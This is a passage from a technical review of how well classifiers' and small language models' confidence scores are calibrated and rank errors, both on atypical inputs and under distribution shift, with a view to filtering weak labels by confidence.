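An approach that takes less compute is to adjust the network's scores without changing its weights. Yuksekgonul and colleagues fitted a separate temperature to each atypicality group and found that more atypical groups needed higher temperatures. A single temperature for all inputs is a compromise between these values. For ResNet18 on ImageNet, using a single temperature cut the ECE of the most atypical fifth of inputs from 0.054 to 0.033, but raised that of the most typical fifth from 0.017 to 0.031.

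*Atypicality-aware recalibration* lets the temperature vary smoothly:

1. Compute $a(x)$ for a set of examples with gold labels, and standardize the values.
2. Choose the coefficients $c_0$, $c_1$, $c_2$ and one correction $S_y$ per class that minimize the cross-entropy on these examples, using
$$\log \hat P_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)=\left(c_2a(x)^2+c_1a(x)+c_0\right)\log\hat P(y\mid x)+S_y+\text{constant}.$$
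3. Apply the same formula to new inputs, with the constant set so that the probabilities sum to 1.

The factor in brackets acts as the inverse of a temperature. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the method fits 1,003 numbers. On the most atypical fifth of inputs, it reduced ResNet18's ECE to 0.017. ResNet50's ECE on that group was 0.078 originally, 0.049 after ordinary temperature scaling and 0.031 after atypicality-aware recalibration. But the benefit depended on how atypicality was measured. When distance to the five nearest neighbours replaced the normal distributions, the method did no better than a single temperature for ResNet50 (0.038 against 0.039).

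The class corrections can also change which label the model predicts. On ImageNet-LT they raised overall accuracy from 44% to 50%. Accuracy on the rarest fifth of classes rose from 11% to 32%, while accuracy on the most common fifth fell from 72% to 63%. The gold-labeled examples had the same balanced mix of classes as the test set, so a developer whose data have a different mix shouldn't expect the same gain.

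Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested atypicality-aware recalibration on photographs of skin conditions, where classifiers may work better on some skin tones than others. Without access to skin tone, the method reached 69% accuracy on its worst skin-tone group. Temperature scaling reached only 63% on its best group, whether it was applied to everyone together or to each skin tone separately. However, 66% of the photographs in the full dataset show inflammatory conditions, so a classifier that always gave that answer would score about 66% overall. The gain in accuracy may therefore be weak evidence of better recognition of rarer conditions. The worst group's ECE under atypicality-aware recalibration was 0.072, close to the best group's 0.062 under temperature scaling.

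Atypicality-aware recalibration can change how labels rank, which a single temperature can't do in a two-way choice. If two labels have the same score, the one with the more atypical input can rank lower after recalibration. This could help find wrong labels, but the tests measured only calibration error and accuracy, so we can't tell from them whether it does.

### Unfamiliar kinds of a familiar class

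Atypicality can only help if the score is high on the inputs where the classifier fails. Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, tested a case where it isn't. They trained image classifiers from scratch to recognize broad categories, such as dogs or fungi, using only some of the subtypes in each. They then tested the classifiers on new images of those subtypes and on subtypes missing from the training data. The broad label was still correct for both. For ResNet-18, a small network, the results were:

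| Dataset | Accuracy, seen | Accuracy, unseen | Confidence, seen | Confidence, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 84.7% | 44.8% | 90.9% | 78.5% |
| ImageNet, 25 categories | 90.0% | 60.0% | 92.6% | 81.2% |
| iNaturalist, 25 orders of species | 75.6% | 62.8% | 85.9% | 81.6% |

On unseen subtypes, confidence fell much less than accuracy. When Su and colleagues corrupted familiar images until a ResNet-50 lost as much accuracy as it did on unseen subtypes, its confidence fell by 17.3 points on average, compared with 9.9 on the unseen subtypes. Confidence also separated correct labels from wrong ones less well. On the ImageNet categories, ResNet-50's error-detection AUROC was 0.931 for seen subtypes and 0.783 for unseen ones, which is still far above chance. A temperature fitted to seen subtypes reduced the ECE on unseen ones only from 0.217 to 0.178.

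The Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class centre failed to distinguish new subtypes from seen ones. It ranked a random unseen-subtype image as more novel than a random seen-subtype one only 45% to 47% of the time. With one covariance matrix for all classes, this distance ranks inputs in the same order as the atypicality score of Yuksekgonul and colleagues, so recalibration by atypicality couldn't have identified these images either. Su and colleagues suggest that a network trained only on broad labels gives all subtypes of a category similar features. With a network already trained on ImageNet's 1,000 narrower classes, the unseen-subtype image ranked as more novel 75% of the time, up from 45%, and the difference in ECE between seen and unseen subtypes fell from 0.192 to 0.128. Weak supervisors that start from a pretrained model may therefore be better at detecting new subtypes, though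 still overconfident on them.

Classifiers did best on categories with many subtypes in the training data. The training data included 117 kinds of dog, and ResNet-50 correctly classified 96% of images of new kinds of dog. The data included three kinds of big cat, and the model correctly classified 96% of images of those three but 5% of images of new ones. To test whether variety was the cause, Su and colleagues varied the number of subtypes per category while keeping the number of images fixed. Increasing the number of subtypes from one to four reduced the difference in ECE between seen and unseen subtypes from 0.306 to 0.226.

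This only loosely fits the idea that training examples with few neighbours lead to overconfidence. In the same experiment, accuracy on unseen subtypes rose from 26% to 46%, but ECE on those subtypes fell by only 0.067. If ECE was close to confidence minus accuracy, as in the main results, average confidence must have risen by about 13 points. More variety seems to have improved the predicted labels rather than lowered the network's confidence.

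### When dropping uncertain labels widens the gap

In *selective classification*, a classifier abstains when its confidence is low. Confidence filtering applies the same rule to weak labels. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested selective classification on five datasets where a classifier can learn a misleading shortcut. For example, chest tubes are a common treatment for fluid around the lungs, so a classifier may learn to look for the tube and miss untreated patients. Groups where the shortcut fails, such as patients with fluid but no tube, don't necessarily have high atypicality scores, but they are uncommon combinations of class and shortcut feature.

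Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the classifiers abstained more, but the worst group's accuracy fell on CelebA, where the task was to identify hair colour. On MultiNLI (MNLI), abstaining on half of all inputs raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75%, while the second-worst group's rose from 77% to 95%.

Jones and colleagues explain this with the *margin* $M$, which is the confidence when a label is right and minus the confidence when it is wrong. Confidence here is $\tfrac12\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ for a two-class problem, so it is zero at $p=0.5$. With a threshold $\tau$, accuracy among the kept labels is

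$$A(\tau)=\frac{P(M\ge\tau)}{P(M\ge\tau)+P(M\le-\tau)}.$$

Suppose the margins in three groups are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and the threshold is 1, which corresponds to a probability of 0.88.

| Mean margin | Accuracy, all labels | Accuracy, kept labels | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 96% | 52% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 68% | 33% |
| −0.25 | 40% | 32% | 33% |

In the last group, more than half the labels are wrong, and the wrong ones tend to have higher scores than the right ones. A stricter threshold therefore lowers the accuracy of the remaining labels. Jones and colleagues prove that for any symmetric margin distribution that is *left-log-concave*, raising the threshold increases accuracy if the group starts at 50% or above and decreases it otherwise. A distribution is left-log-concave if the logarithm of its cumulative distribution function is concave below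 the mean.

A group above 50% can still fall further behind, as the middle row does. For comparison, Jones and colleagues imagine a rule that drops the same numbers of right and wrong labels but picks them at random across groups. If every group is more than half right, the real threshold can match this rule on the worst group at every setting only if

$$\frac{f_{\text{worst}}(0)}{1-A_{\text{worst}}(0)}\ \ge\ \frac{f_{\text{others}}(0)}{1-A_{\text{others}}(0)},$$

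where $f(0)$ is the density of margins at zero. In other words, the worst group needs at least as many barely confident labels per error as the other groups. In the table, this ratio is 0.96 for the middle group and 1.53 for the top one, so the condition fails. It is hard to meet whenever one group has a much higher error rate.

The remedy tested was *group DRO*, which trains a classifier to minimize the loss of whichever group is doing worst. This training made the groups' margins more alike, and abstaining then improved the worst group on every dataset. But group DRO requires a group label for every training example.

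### Model size

These experiments don't show that smaller models are especially overconfident on atypical inputs. ResNet-152 had a higher ECE than ResNet-18 on the most atypical fifth of ImageNet, although each network's own features defined its atypicality groups. After scaling with a single temperature, their ECEs were 0.037 and 0.033, respectively. In the subtype tests on three datasets derived from ImageNet, ViT-B/16 had the largest calibration gap on two and ConvNeXt-T had the largest on the third. Both are newer and larger designs than ResNet-18.

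Most of the direct evidence for small models comes from image classifiers. There is less for small language models, and it comes from RoBERTa on sentence pairs, BERT in the experiments on abstaining, and Alpaca on a few text tasks, if seven billion parameters counts as small. Applying the account of training or the subtype results to small language models is an inference, and Su and colleagues say the subtype effect is untested in language models.

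## What distribution shift does to confidence

When a weak supervisor is trained on one kind of data and used to label another, its confidence should fall as much as its accuracy. Often it doesn't, for two reasons. Some inputs lie so far from the training data that the network's logits become very large, which makes its confidence high. Others resemble the training data, so the network stays confident, but the features it relies on no longer predict the label.

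### Far from the training data

Many networks consist of *ReLU* units, which output zero when their input is negative and pass it on unchanged when it is positive. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that multiplying almost any input by a large enough number makes such a network nearly certain of one class. The proof goes as follows:

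1. As long as the same units are switched on, the network only multiplies and adds. The space of inputs therefore divides into a finite number of regions, and within each region the logit of class $k$ is $v_k \cdot x + a_k$ for some fixed $v_k$ and $a_k$.
2. Multiply an input $x$ by a growing number $\alpha$, so that it moves outwards along a ray. The regions are convex, so the ray can't leave one and come back to it later. Since there are only finitely many regions, the ray must eventually stay in one of them for good.
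3. From then on, the logit of class $k$ is $\alpha\,(v_k \cdot x) + a_k$. The class with the largest $v_k \cdot x$ pulls away from the others at a constant rate, so its softmax probability tends to 1.

The proof fails in directions where two classes tie for the largest $v_k \cdot x$. These directions are extremely rare unless two classes have identical $v_k$ in an outer region, which Hein and colleagues consider very unlikely in a normally trained network.

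Suppose a classifier with two classes, A and B, takes a single number $x$ as its input, and all its training examples lay between 0 and 4. It has two ReLU units, and the logit of A minus the logit of B is

$$d(x) = 2\max(0,\,x-1) - 1.5\max(0,\,x-3) - 1.$$

The probability of A is $\sigma(d(x))$. Above $x=3$ both units are on, and $d(x) = 0.5x + 1.5$.

| $x$ | $d(x)$ | Confidence in A | Confidence in A at $T=2$ |
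|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.5 | 0.971 | 0.852 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 0.9985 | 0.963 |
| 20 | 11.5 | 0.99999 | 0.997 |
| 40 | 21.5 | above 0.999999 | 0.99998 |

The classifier's confidence keeps rising as inputs move above 4, although it has no evidence about them. A higher temperature slows this rise but doesn't stop it, so an input far enough out will pass any threshold below 1. Below $x=1$, both units are off and $d(x)=-1$, so confidence in B stays at 0.73 however far $x$ falls. This case is exceptional because neither logit changes with $x$.

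A *radial basis function* network is an exception. It computes its logits from the distances between the input and the training examples, and each example's contribution fades with distance. Hein and colleagues prove that far from the training data, the network's confidence falls to $1/K$ for $K$ classes, which is the confidence of a random guess.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values have a maximum. Hein and colleagues multiplied the pixel values of random noise images until a CIFAR-10 classifier was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 8.1, which puts most pixels out of range. After they forced the pixels back into range, the classifier was still more than 95% confident on nearly all of these images. The effect was milder on real photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the classifier's classes. Its average confidence on them was 80%, compared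 with 95% on its own test images.

Hein and colleagues then trained the classifier to give low confidence on noise. Its average confidence dropped to 26% on house numbers but stayed at 76% on CIFAR-100, whose pictures look much more like its training images. This training can therefore help much more with inputs that look nothing like the training data than with those that resemble it.

It is also unclear how well the theorem applies to language models. A sentence can't be multiplied by a number the way a numerical input can, and most language models are transformers, whose attention layers aren't piecewise linear.

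### Close to the training data

A weak supervisor is more likely to encounter inputs that look ordinary but contain a familiar cue whose meaning has changed. Suppose a supervisor learns to tell praise from complaint in film reviews, where "unpredictable" is praise 90% of the time. It therefore labels reviews containing the word as positive with a score of 0.9. A developer then uses the supervisor on car reviews, where "unpredictable" often describes the steering, and the same label is right only half the time. Each word is familiar and the logits are no larger than before, so the score is still 0.9. An atypicality score might not flag these reviews either.

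This kind of shift can damage the ranking of confidence scores as well as their level. Suppose half of the reviews contain "unpredictable" and the other half contain a weaker cue. The model gives reviews with the weaker cue a score of 0.7 and is right on 70% of them, for both films and cars.

| | Film reviews | Car reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of labels scored 0.9 | 90% | 50% |
| Accuracy of labels scored 0.7 | 70% | 70% |
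| Accuracy of all labels | 80% | 60% |
| Error-detection AUROC | 0.66 | 0.40 |

Keeping only labels with a confidence score above 0.8 raises the share of correct labels from 80% to 90% on film reviews. On car reviews it lowers the share from 60% to 50%, so the developer would do better to keep all the labels there.

### Early measurements

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues at Google ran the first large comparison of confidence under shift in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019). They trained networks on ordinary data and tested them on increasingly distorted versions of it. For images, they used 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur and fog, at five levels of severity. For a network that predicted clicks on online advertisements, they replaced a growing share of the category values in its inputs with random ones.

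The study compared the plain softmax score with several alternatives, including temperature scaling fitted on undistorted data. Another was an *ensemble*, which averages the probabilities of ten networks trained from different random starting points. A third was *dropout* at test time, which averages many runs of one network with random units switched off. The table gives each method's ECE across the distorted datasets. The upper quartile is the ECE that a quarter of these datasets exceeded.

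| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile | Ad clicks, median | Ad clicks, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 | 0.097 | 0.135 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 | 0.113 | 0.149 |
| Ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 | 0.100 | 0.141 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 | 0.085 | 0.116 |

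Accuracy and calibration both got worse as distortion increased, with every method tested. On images, temperature scaling gave better calibration than unscaled scores, but most of the calibration it achieved on clean images was lost under severe corruption. On ad-click prediction, it made calibration worse.

Ensembles did best on images. Averaging lowers confidence when the networks disagree: if three networks give "cat" a probability of 0.9 and two give it 0.1, the average is 0.58. An ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit. Doubling the width of a single network didn't improve its calibration under moderate or severe corruption, so the ensemble's advantage didn't come only from having more parameters. On ad clicks, the ensemble had a better Brier score than a single network but no better ECE.

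Ovadia and colleagues also measured accuracy among predictions above a given confidence, which is more relevant to confidence filtering. Ensembles and dropout had higher accuracy at high thresholds on corrupted images. But a method can achieve this just by giving lower scores, so that fewer predictions pass the threshold. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether these methods were better at ranking correct predictions above wrong ones. In a test on bacterial DNA that mixed familiar classes with classes absent from training, even the best method was right on fewer than 65% of the predictions it made with a confidence of at least 0.9.

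### Newer image models

*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared families of image classifiers, including two newer designs that don't use convolutions, the Vision Transformer (ViT) and MLP-Mixer. Both were well calibrated on ordinary ImageNet photographs, and their calibration declined more slowly than that of older designs as the photographs became more corrupted. Within most families, larger models also kept their calibration better under severe corruption.

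The EfficientNet-NoisyStudent models were underconfident on clean photographs, and their ECE *fell* as corruption increased. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found the same pattern in three other classifiers, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA. On ImageNet-V2, a new set of photographs collected in the same way as the original test set, their ECE was 0.022 to 0.037 lower than on ImageNet. For three older designs (ResNet, ViT and Swin Transformer), it was 0.016 to 0.051 higher.

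According to both teams, shift raises confidence relative to accuracy, so a model that starts out underconfident can become better calibrated before it becomes overconfident. ConvNeXt labelled 86.2% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly with an ECE of 0.094. If almost all of that calibration error was underconfidence, its average confidence was about 77%. If accuracy then fell by nine points and confidence stayed the same, the gap between their averages would close, even though the confidence scores carried no more information than before.

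Removing the underconfidence beforehand also removes the improvement under shift, as this explanation predicts. Temperature scaling on clean photographs cut ConvNeXt's ECE on such photographs from 0.094 to 0.016. But once Hekler and colleagues had recalibrated the newer models, severe corruption raised their ECE. EVA's ECE was 0.018 higher with temperature scaling than without it at the fourth level of corruption, and 0.034 higher at the fifth. An underconfident model needs a temperature below 1, which raises its scores, and that is the wrong direction once the data have shifted. Minderer and colleagues likewise found that after temperature scaling, ECE rose with corruption in every model family, including EfficientNet-NoisyStudent.

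Minderer and colleagues suspect that *label smoothing* caused that family's underconfidence. Label smoothing trains a network to give the labelled class a probability somewhat below 1 and to spread the remainder over the other classes. They trained EfficientNet-B4 networks with different amounts of smoothing. Before temperature scaling, the best amount depended on how corrupted the test images were. After scaling, networks trained without smoothing had the lowest ECE at every level of corruption. Smoothing had lowered all the confidence scores, which helps when corruption lowers accuracy.

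Still, a low starting point doesn't explain the whole difference. Hekler and colleagues found that shift moved the newer models only slightly towards overconfidence and the older ones much further. Even after recalibration, the newer models had lower ECE on shifted images. The reason is disputed. Minderer and colleagues attribute the difference to architecture, because increasing the pretraining data 300-fold had no consistent effect on calibration, although they measured this on familiar photographs. Hekler and colleagues attribute it to training, because when they fine-tuned ConvNeXt and BEiT on skin-lesion images and then corrupted the test images, ECE rose along with the error rate, as it does in older models.

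The comparison on ImageNet-A exaggerates the gap between model generations, because the dataset's photographs were selected for fooling a ResNet-50, one of the older models compared.

Hekler and colleagues show that newer models have a better *level* of confidence under shift, but not a better *ranking*. They report several versions of calibration error along with the Brier score and log-likelihood, none of which isolates discrimination. A lower ECE doesn't imply a better ranking, since in the earlier example of two supervisors with the same accuracy, the one with the lower ECE had the worse ranking.

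### Ranking errors in question answering

*Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (Kamath, Jia and Liang, 2020) provides evidence on ranking in a language task. The study used BERT-base, a language model with about 110 million parameters, trained to answer questions by picking out a phrase from a passage. The training questions came from SQuAD, a dataset about Wikipedia articles. Half of the test questions also came from SQuAD, and the other half came from one of five other datasets, which included trivia and questions about news stories. BERT correctly answered 81% of the SQuAD questions, but only 18% to 48% of those in each of the other datasets.

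When BERT gave an answer a confidence of 0.6, it was right about 80% of the time on the SQuAD half of the questions and about 45% of the time on the half from other datasets. BERT looked underconfident on SQuAD partly because the test accepts several answers to each question. When Kamath and colleagues accepted only one, BERT was well calibrated on SQuAD but still overconfident on the other datasets.

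They then kept only the most confident answers, lowering the threshold until accuracy among those answers was 80% or 90%. The table shows what happened to each half, calculated from their averages.

| | SQuAD | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all answers | 81% | 39% |
| Accuracy of kept answers, 80% overall | 92% | 58% |
| Share kept, 80% overall | 59% | 37% |
| Accuracy of kept answers, 90% overall | 97% | 71% |
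| Share kept, 90% overall | 29% | 14% |

Confidence was clearly somewhat informative about errors on unfamiliar questions, since stricter thresholds raised accuracy there from 39% to 58% and then to 71%. This is much better than the result for the car reviews above, where a threshold made things worse. But a developer who saw only the 80% overall would not know that 42% of the kept answers to unfamiliar questions were wrong, or that these made up about three-quarters of the remaining errors. Purity measured on familiar data, or on a mixture, is a poor guide to purity on the data where the supervisor is weakest.

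Some of the measured overconfidence came from overly strict gold labels, which make a supervisor look worse on unfamiliar data than it is. Kamath and colleagues trained an improved version of their system on news questions, then read 100 of its worst confident errors on trivia questions. In 62 of them, the system's answer was a valid alternative to the gold answer or differed from it only slightly. The same was true of 34 out of 100 errors on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts.

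Kamath and colleagues found that dropping questions that looked unfamiliar worked less well than dropping those on which BERT had low confidence. At 80% accuracy, a classifier trained to recognize questions from outside SQuAD kept only 38% of all answers, while filtering by BERT's confidence kept 48%. The classifier did worse because BERT answers many unfamiliar questions correctly, and how unfamiliar a question looks is a poor guide to whether BERT will get it right.

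### Recalibrating for a shift

If a developer had plenty of gold labels from the new data, they could fit the temperature on that data. The remedies for shift are designed to work without those labels, so each has to assume something about the new data instead.

A developer can fit the temperature on data that have shifted in a similar way to the new data, for example by corrupting images that already have gold labels. This assumes that the new data have shifted about as far as the corrupted images. Minderer and colleagues found that the ideal temperature generally rose with the severity of the corruption, so a temperature that suits heavy corruption will make a model underconfident on clean images.

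Kamath and colleagues instead trained a second model, which they call a *calibrator*, to predict whether BERT's answer is right. It is a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote, and it works as follows:

1. Collect 2,000 questions with gold labels from SQuAD, which BERT hasn't trained on, and 2,000 from one other dataset.
2. Run BERT on each question and record whether its answer was right.
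3. Train the random forest to predict this from seven numbers: BERT's five highest probabilities, the length of the passage and the length of the answer.
4. Use the forest's prediction as the confidence score on a mixture of SQuAD and a dataset that neither model has seen.

This assumes that signs of error in one unfamiliar dataset also indicate error in another. The assumption held best between similar datasets. Examples from TriviaQA helped with SearchQA and vice versa, since both use web page snippets as passages. No other dataset helped much with HotpotQA.

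The calibrator raised the share of answers kept at 80% accuracy from 48% to 56%, while a perfect ranking would have kept 75%. Most of the gain didn't depend on training with unfamiliar data, because a calibrator trained only on SQuAD kept 54%. Passage length accounted for a large part of the gain, and without it the full calibrator kept only 52%. Longer passages contain more possible answers, and passage length also differs between datasets, so it helps distinguish familiar questions from unfamiliar ones.

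The benefit was also almost entirely on familiar questions. By the same arithmetic as in the table, the calibrator kept about 76% of the SQuAD answers instead of 59%. On the other datasets it kept 36% instead of 37%, and accuracy among those answers rose only from 58% to 60%. The calibrator had largely corrected the mismatch between the two halves, which allowed a lower threshold for SQuAD. When all the test questions were unfamiliar, it did hardly better than BERT's own confidence. Kamath and colleagues take this as a sign that BERT's confidence works well on a single kind of data, but it could also mean that their seven numbers contain little further information about errors on such data.

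Kamath and colleagues also added 2,000 gold-labeled examples from the target dataset to BERT's training data and used its ordinary confidence score, which worked better than the calibrator. This approach improves the model's predictions as well as its confidence scores, so a developer who has that many gold labels may prefer to use them for training rather than recalibration.

### Small models under shift

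The most direct evidence on model size comes from Minderer and colleagues, who found that larger models tended to be slightly worse calibrated on familiar photographs. For example, a large ViT had an ECE of 0.017 and an error rate of 11.8%, while a smaller one had 0.010 and 19.4%. When the images were severely corrupted, the larger models were better calibrated in most families, especially after temperature scaling. A small model that looks well calibrated in testing may therefore lose more of its calibration than a larger one when the data change.

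Part of this difference could come from a bias in ECE. Even in a perfectly calibrated bin, accuracy differs from confidence by chance, and it differs most when about half of the predictions are right. In the bins Minderer and colleagues used for ImageNet (100 bins of 400 photographs each), chance alone produces a typical gap of 2.5 percentage points at 50% accuracy and 1.5 points at 90%. Small models lose accuracy sooner under corruption, which can inflate their measured ECE. However, Minderer and colleagues got consistent results with other versions of ECE and with the Brier score, so this bias is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

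The other evidence on size is limited. Ovadia and colleagues found no benefit from doubling the width of a network, but this is a smaller change than the largest one Minderer and colleagues tested, where models in the same family differed in size by a factor of 37. Hekler and colleagues compared designs rather than sizes, and Kamath and colleagues tested only one size of BERT.

For labelling, how well confidence ranks errors matters more than calibration, but a comparison of that ranking across model sizes is missing. Minderer and colleagues calculated the penalty when a model can abstain at low confidence, and larger models had a lower penalty at most practical settings. But larger models also make fewer errors, so their lower penalty doesn't mean that their confidence is better at distinguishing errors from correct answers. The BERT results show that a small language model's confidence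 can still rank its answers usefully on unfamiliar questions, even when the scores are far too high.

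## Confidence in small language models

Kamath and colleagues took BERT's confidence from its output probabilities. Newer small language models write their answers as text, so a developer can also ask for a confidence score in the prompt, even without access to the probabilities. Shen tested how useful this stated confidence is in eleven models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families.

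### Stated confidence from 0.5B to 14B

Each model answered 1,271 grade-school science questions from ARC-Challenge and 617 questions from TruthfulQA, whose wrong options reflect common misconceptions. Shen prompted the models for the letter of an answer and a whole number for confidence, then divided that number by 100. Shen noticed that the correct option came first in all 817 questions of this version of TruthfulQA, so a model that always chose A would have scored 100%. Shuffling the options cut that strategy's score to 24.8%.

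| Model | ARC accuracy | ARC ECE | ARC AUROC | TruthfulQA accuracy | TruthfulQA ECE | TruthfulQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 33.7% | 0.497 | 0.522 | 22.4% | 0.631 | 0.477 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 66.5% | 0.210 | 0.492 | 42.9% | 0.412 | 0.495 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 75.0% | 0.229 | 0.554 | 59.0% | 0.389 | 0.537 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.9% | 0.043 | 0.579 | 69.2% | 0.211 | 0.581 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.8% | 0.023 | 0.655 | 78.5% | 0.129 | 0.629 |
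| Llama3.2-1B | 26.4% | 0.546 | 0.531 | 24.8% | 0.539 | 0.503 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 63.5% | 0.240 | 0.533 | 41.6% | 0.425 | 0.468 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 75.8% | 0.164 | 0.538 | 50.7% | 0.401 | 0.519 |
| Gemma3-1B | 25.5% | 0.687 | 0.516 | 23.7% | 0.675 | 0.489 |
| Gemma3-4B | 72.6% | 0.224 | 0.544 | 41.2% | 0.541 | 0.527 |
| Gemma3-12B | 89.2% | 0.068 | 0.509 | 67.1% | 0.262 | 0.640 |

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2022, mostly with models that had no chat training, that calibration improves with scale. It improves here too, because larger models are more accurate, not because they give more careful scores. Median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model on both tasks, so the gap between confidence and accuracy shrank as accuracy rose. The Gemma models' ECE on ARC fell from 0.687 to 0.224 to 0.068 as their accuracy rose. If nearly all of that error was overconfidence,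 their average confidence barely changed, from 0.94 to 0.95 to 0.96.

Other comparisons suggest the same. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) found lower ECE in stronger models but notes that this may largely reflect their higher accuracy. *Confident or Seek Stronger* (2025) examined over 1,500 set-ups in which a small model passes questions to a larger one when its confidence is low, and found that the distribution of confidence scores depended more on the small model and the scoring method than on the data. The pattern may not extend to much larger models. In *Models in the Same Family are NOT Trust-Equivalent* (2025), a 7B and a 13B model averaged about 99% stated confidence on both tasks tested, while the 70B model was somewhat underconfident.

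Stated confidence also separated correct answers from wrong ones poorly. Every model under 2B had an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.54, and the best for any model was 0.655. With this many questions, an AUROC within about 0.05 of 0.5 could be due to chance, so Llama3.2-3B's 0.468 on TruthfulQA doesn't show that it tended to state higher confidence for wrong answers than for correct ones. High accuracy didn't guarantee good separation. Gemma3-12B answered 89.2% of ARC questions correctly, but its AUROC there was 0.509, lower than its 0.640 on the harder TruthfulQA.

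### What rescaling can't repair

No strictly increasing rescaling can improve these rankings, as the first section explained. Temperature scaling also can't calibrate a model whose stated confidence $c$ is always above 0.5 but whose accuracy is below 0.5, and Shen's proof gives a minimum for the error that remains. Writing $\text{logit}(c)$ for $\log\frac{c}{1-c}$, which is positive when $c > 0.5$, the rescaled confidence is

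$$\hat c = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\text{logit}(c)}{T}\right) > \frac12 \quad \text{for every } T > 0.$$

The average rescaled confidence is then also above 0.5. ECE is at least as large as the gap between average confidence and accuracy, because gaps in different bins can cancel in an average but not in a sum of absolute values. Therefore

$$\text{ECE} \;\ge\; \left|\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \hat c_i - \text{acc}\right| \;>\; \frac12 - \text{acc}.$$

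Qwen2.5-0.5B got 22.4% of TruthfulQA right, so no temperature could bring its ECE below 0.276 under these assumptions. The best temperature Shen found gave 0.283. In eight of the 22 combinations of model and task, the fitted temperature was the highest value allowed. Shen reports that all eight had an ECE within one percentage point of the lower bound, but the accuracies in the table imply that only five did. Qwen2.5-1.5B on TruthfulQA was three points above it.

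Platt scaling avoids the problem because its offset can move every score below 0.5. It cut Gemma3-1B's ECE on ARC from 0.687 to 0.030, while temperature scaling cut it only to 0.262. After Platt scaling, Gemma3-1B resembles the constant supervisor from the first section. Its average score is close to its accuracy, about a quarter, but its scores barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.516).

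Temperature scaling also has to be fitted separately for each model and task. Across the 14 model-task combinations where it was feasible, the average ECE was 0.157 with one temperature for all combinations, 0.155 with one per task, and 0.072 with one per combination.

### Thresholds on a second task

A developer might set a threshold on data with gold labels and reuse it on harder data that has none. Shen tried this with five models, choosing thresholds that kept the error rate on ARC at or below 20% and applying them to TruthfulQA.

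| Model | Wrong, all TruthfulQA answers | Share kept | Wrong, kept answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.8% | 99.8% | 30.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 21.5% | 99.8% | 21.3% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 49.3% | 95.9% | 49.6% |
| Gemma3-4B | 58.8% | 14.4% | 50.6% |
| Gemma3-12B | 32.9% | 99.4% | 32.6% |

All five models exceeded the limit, and for four of them the filter let nearly every answer through. Fitting a separate temperature for each task helped Gemma3-12B, which then kept 34.8% of its answers, with 20.9% of those wrong. It didn't help Llama3.1-8B, which still kept nearly all of its answers, and Gemma3-4B kept none.

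Shen then tested which models could meet the 20% limit with a statistical guarantee, using 200 gold-labeled questions from the same task. Only three of the 22 combinations passed, and none passed at 10%. In two of the three, filtering by confidence lowered the error rate only slightly. On ARC, Qwen2.5-14B kept 99.8% of its answers and its error rate fell from 8.2% to 8.1%, while Qwen2.5-7B kept 93.3% and its error rate fell from 12.1% to 10.8%. Filtering helped substantially only for Qwen2.5-14B on TruthfulQA, where dropping 56% of the answers cut the error rate from 21.5% to 14.2%.

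These are all multiple-choice results from *quantized* models, which store their weights at reduced precision to save memory. Quantization is unlikely to explain such weak rankings. Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* that it typically changed the quality of confidence scores by less than 5% in the Qwen3 family. The wording of the prompt may matter more. When Shen reworded it for three models, AUROC on TruthfulQA was between 0.54 and 0.58, so Qwen2.5-14B must have fallen at least about five points from its original 0.629.

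### Predicting success on terminal tasks

Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, tested confidence on longer tasks, in which a model types commands into a computer's terminal to, for example, repair a code repository or configure a server. They compared GLM-5.2, a 744B-parameter frontier model, with two 9B models, Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B. Tmax-9B is a version of Qwen3.5-9B trained further on terminal tasks. Before starting a task, each model read the instructions and estimated its chance of success. The researchers averaged five such estimates and compared the average with the model's success rate over repeated attempts.

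| Model | Success, TBLite | Overconfidence, TBLite | Success, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Overconfidence, Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 72.8% | 13 points | 62.3% | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 55.1% | 22 points | 31.5% | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.0% | 38 points | 21.6% | 41 points |

As in Shen's study, the models' success rates differed more than their confidence. Adding the TBLite columns gives average predictions of about 86%, 77% and 80%. GLM-5.2's success rate was 31 percentage points higher than Qwen3.5-9B's, but its average prediction was only about six points higher.

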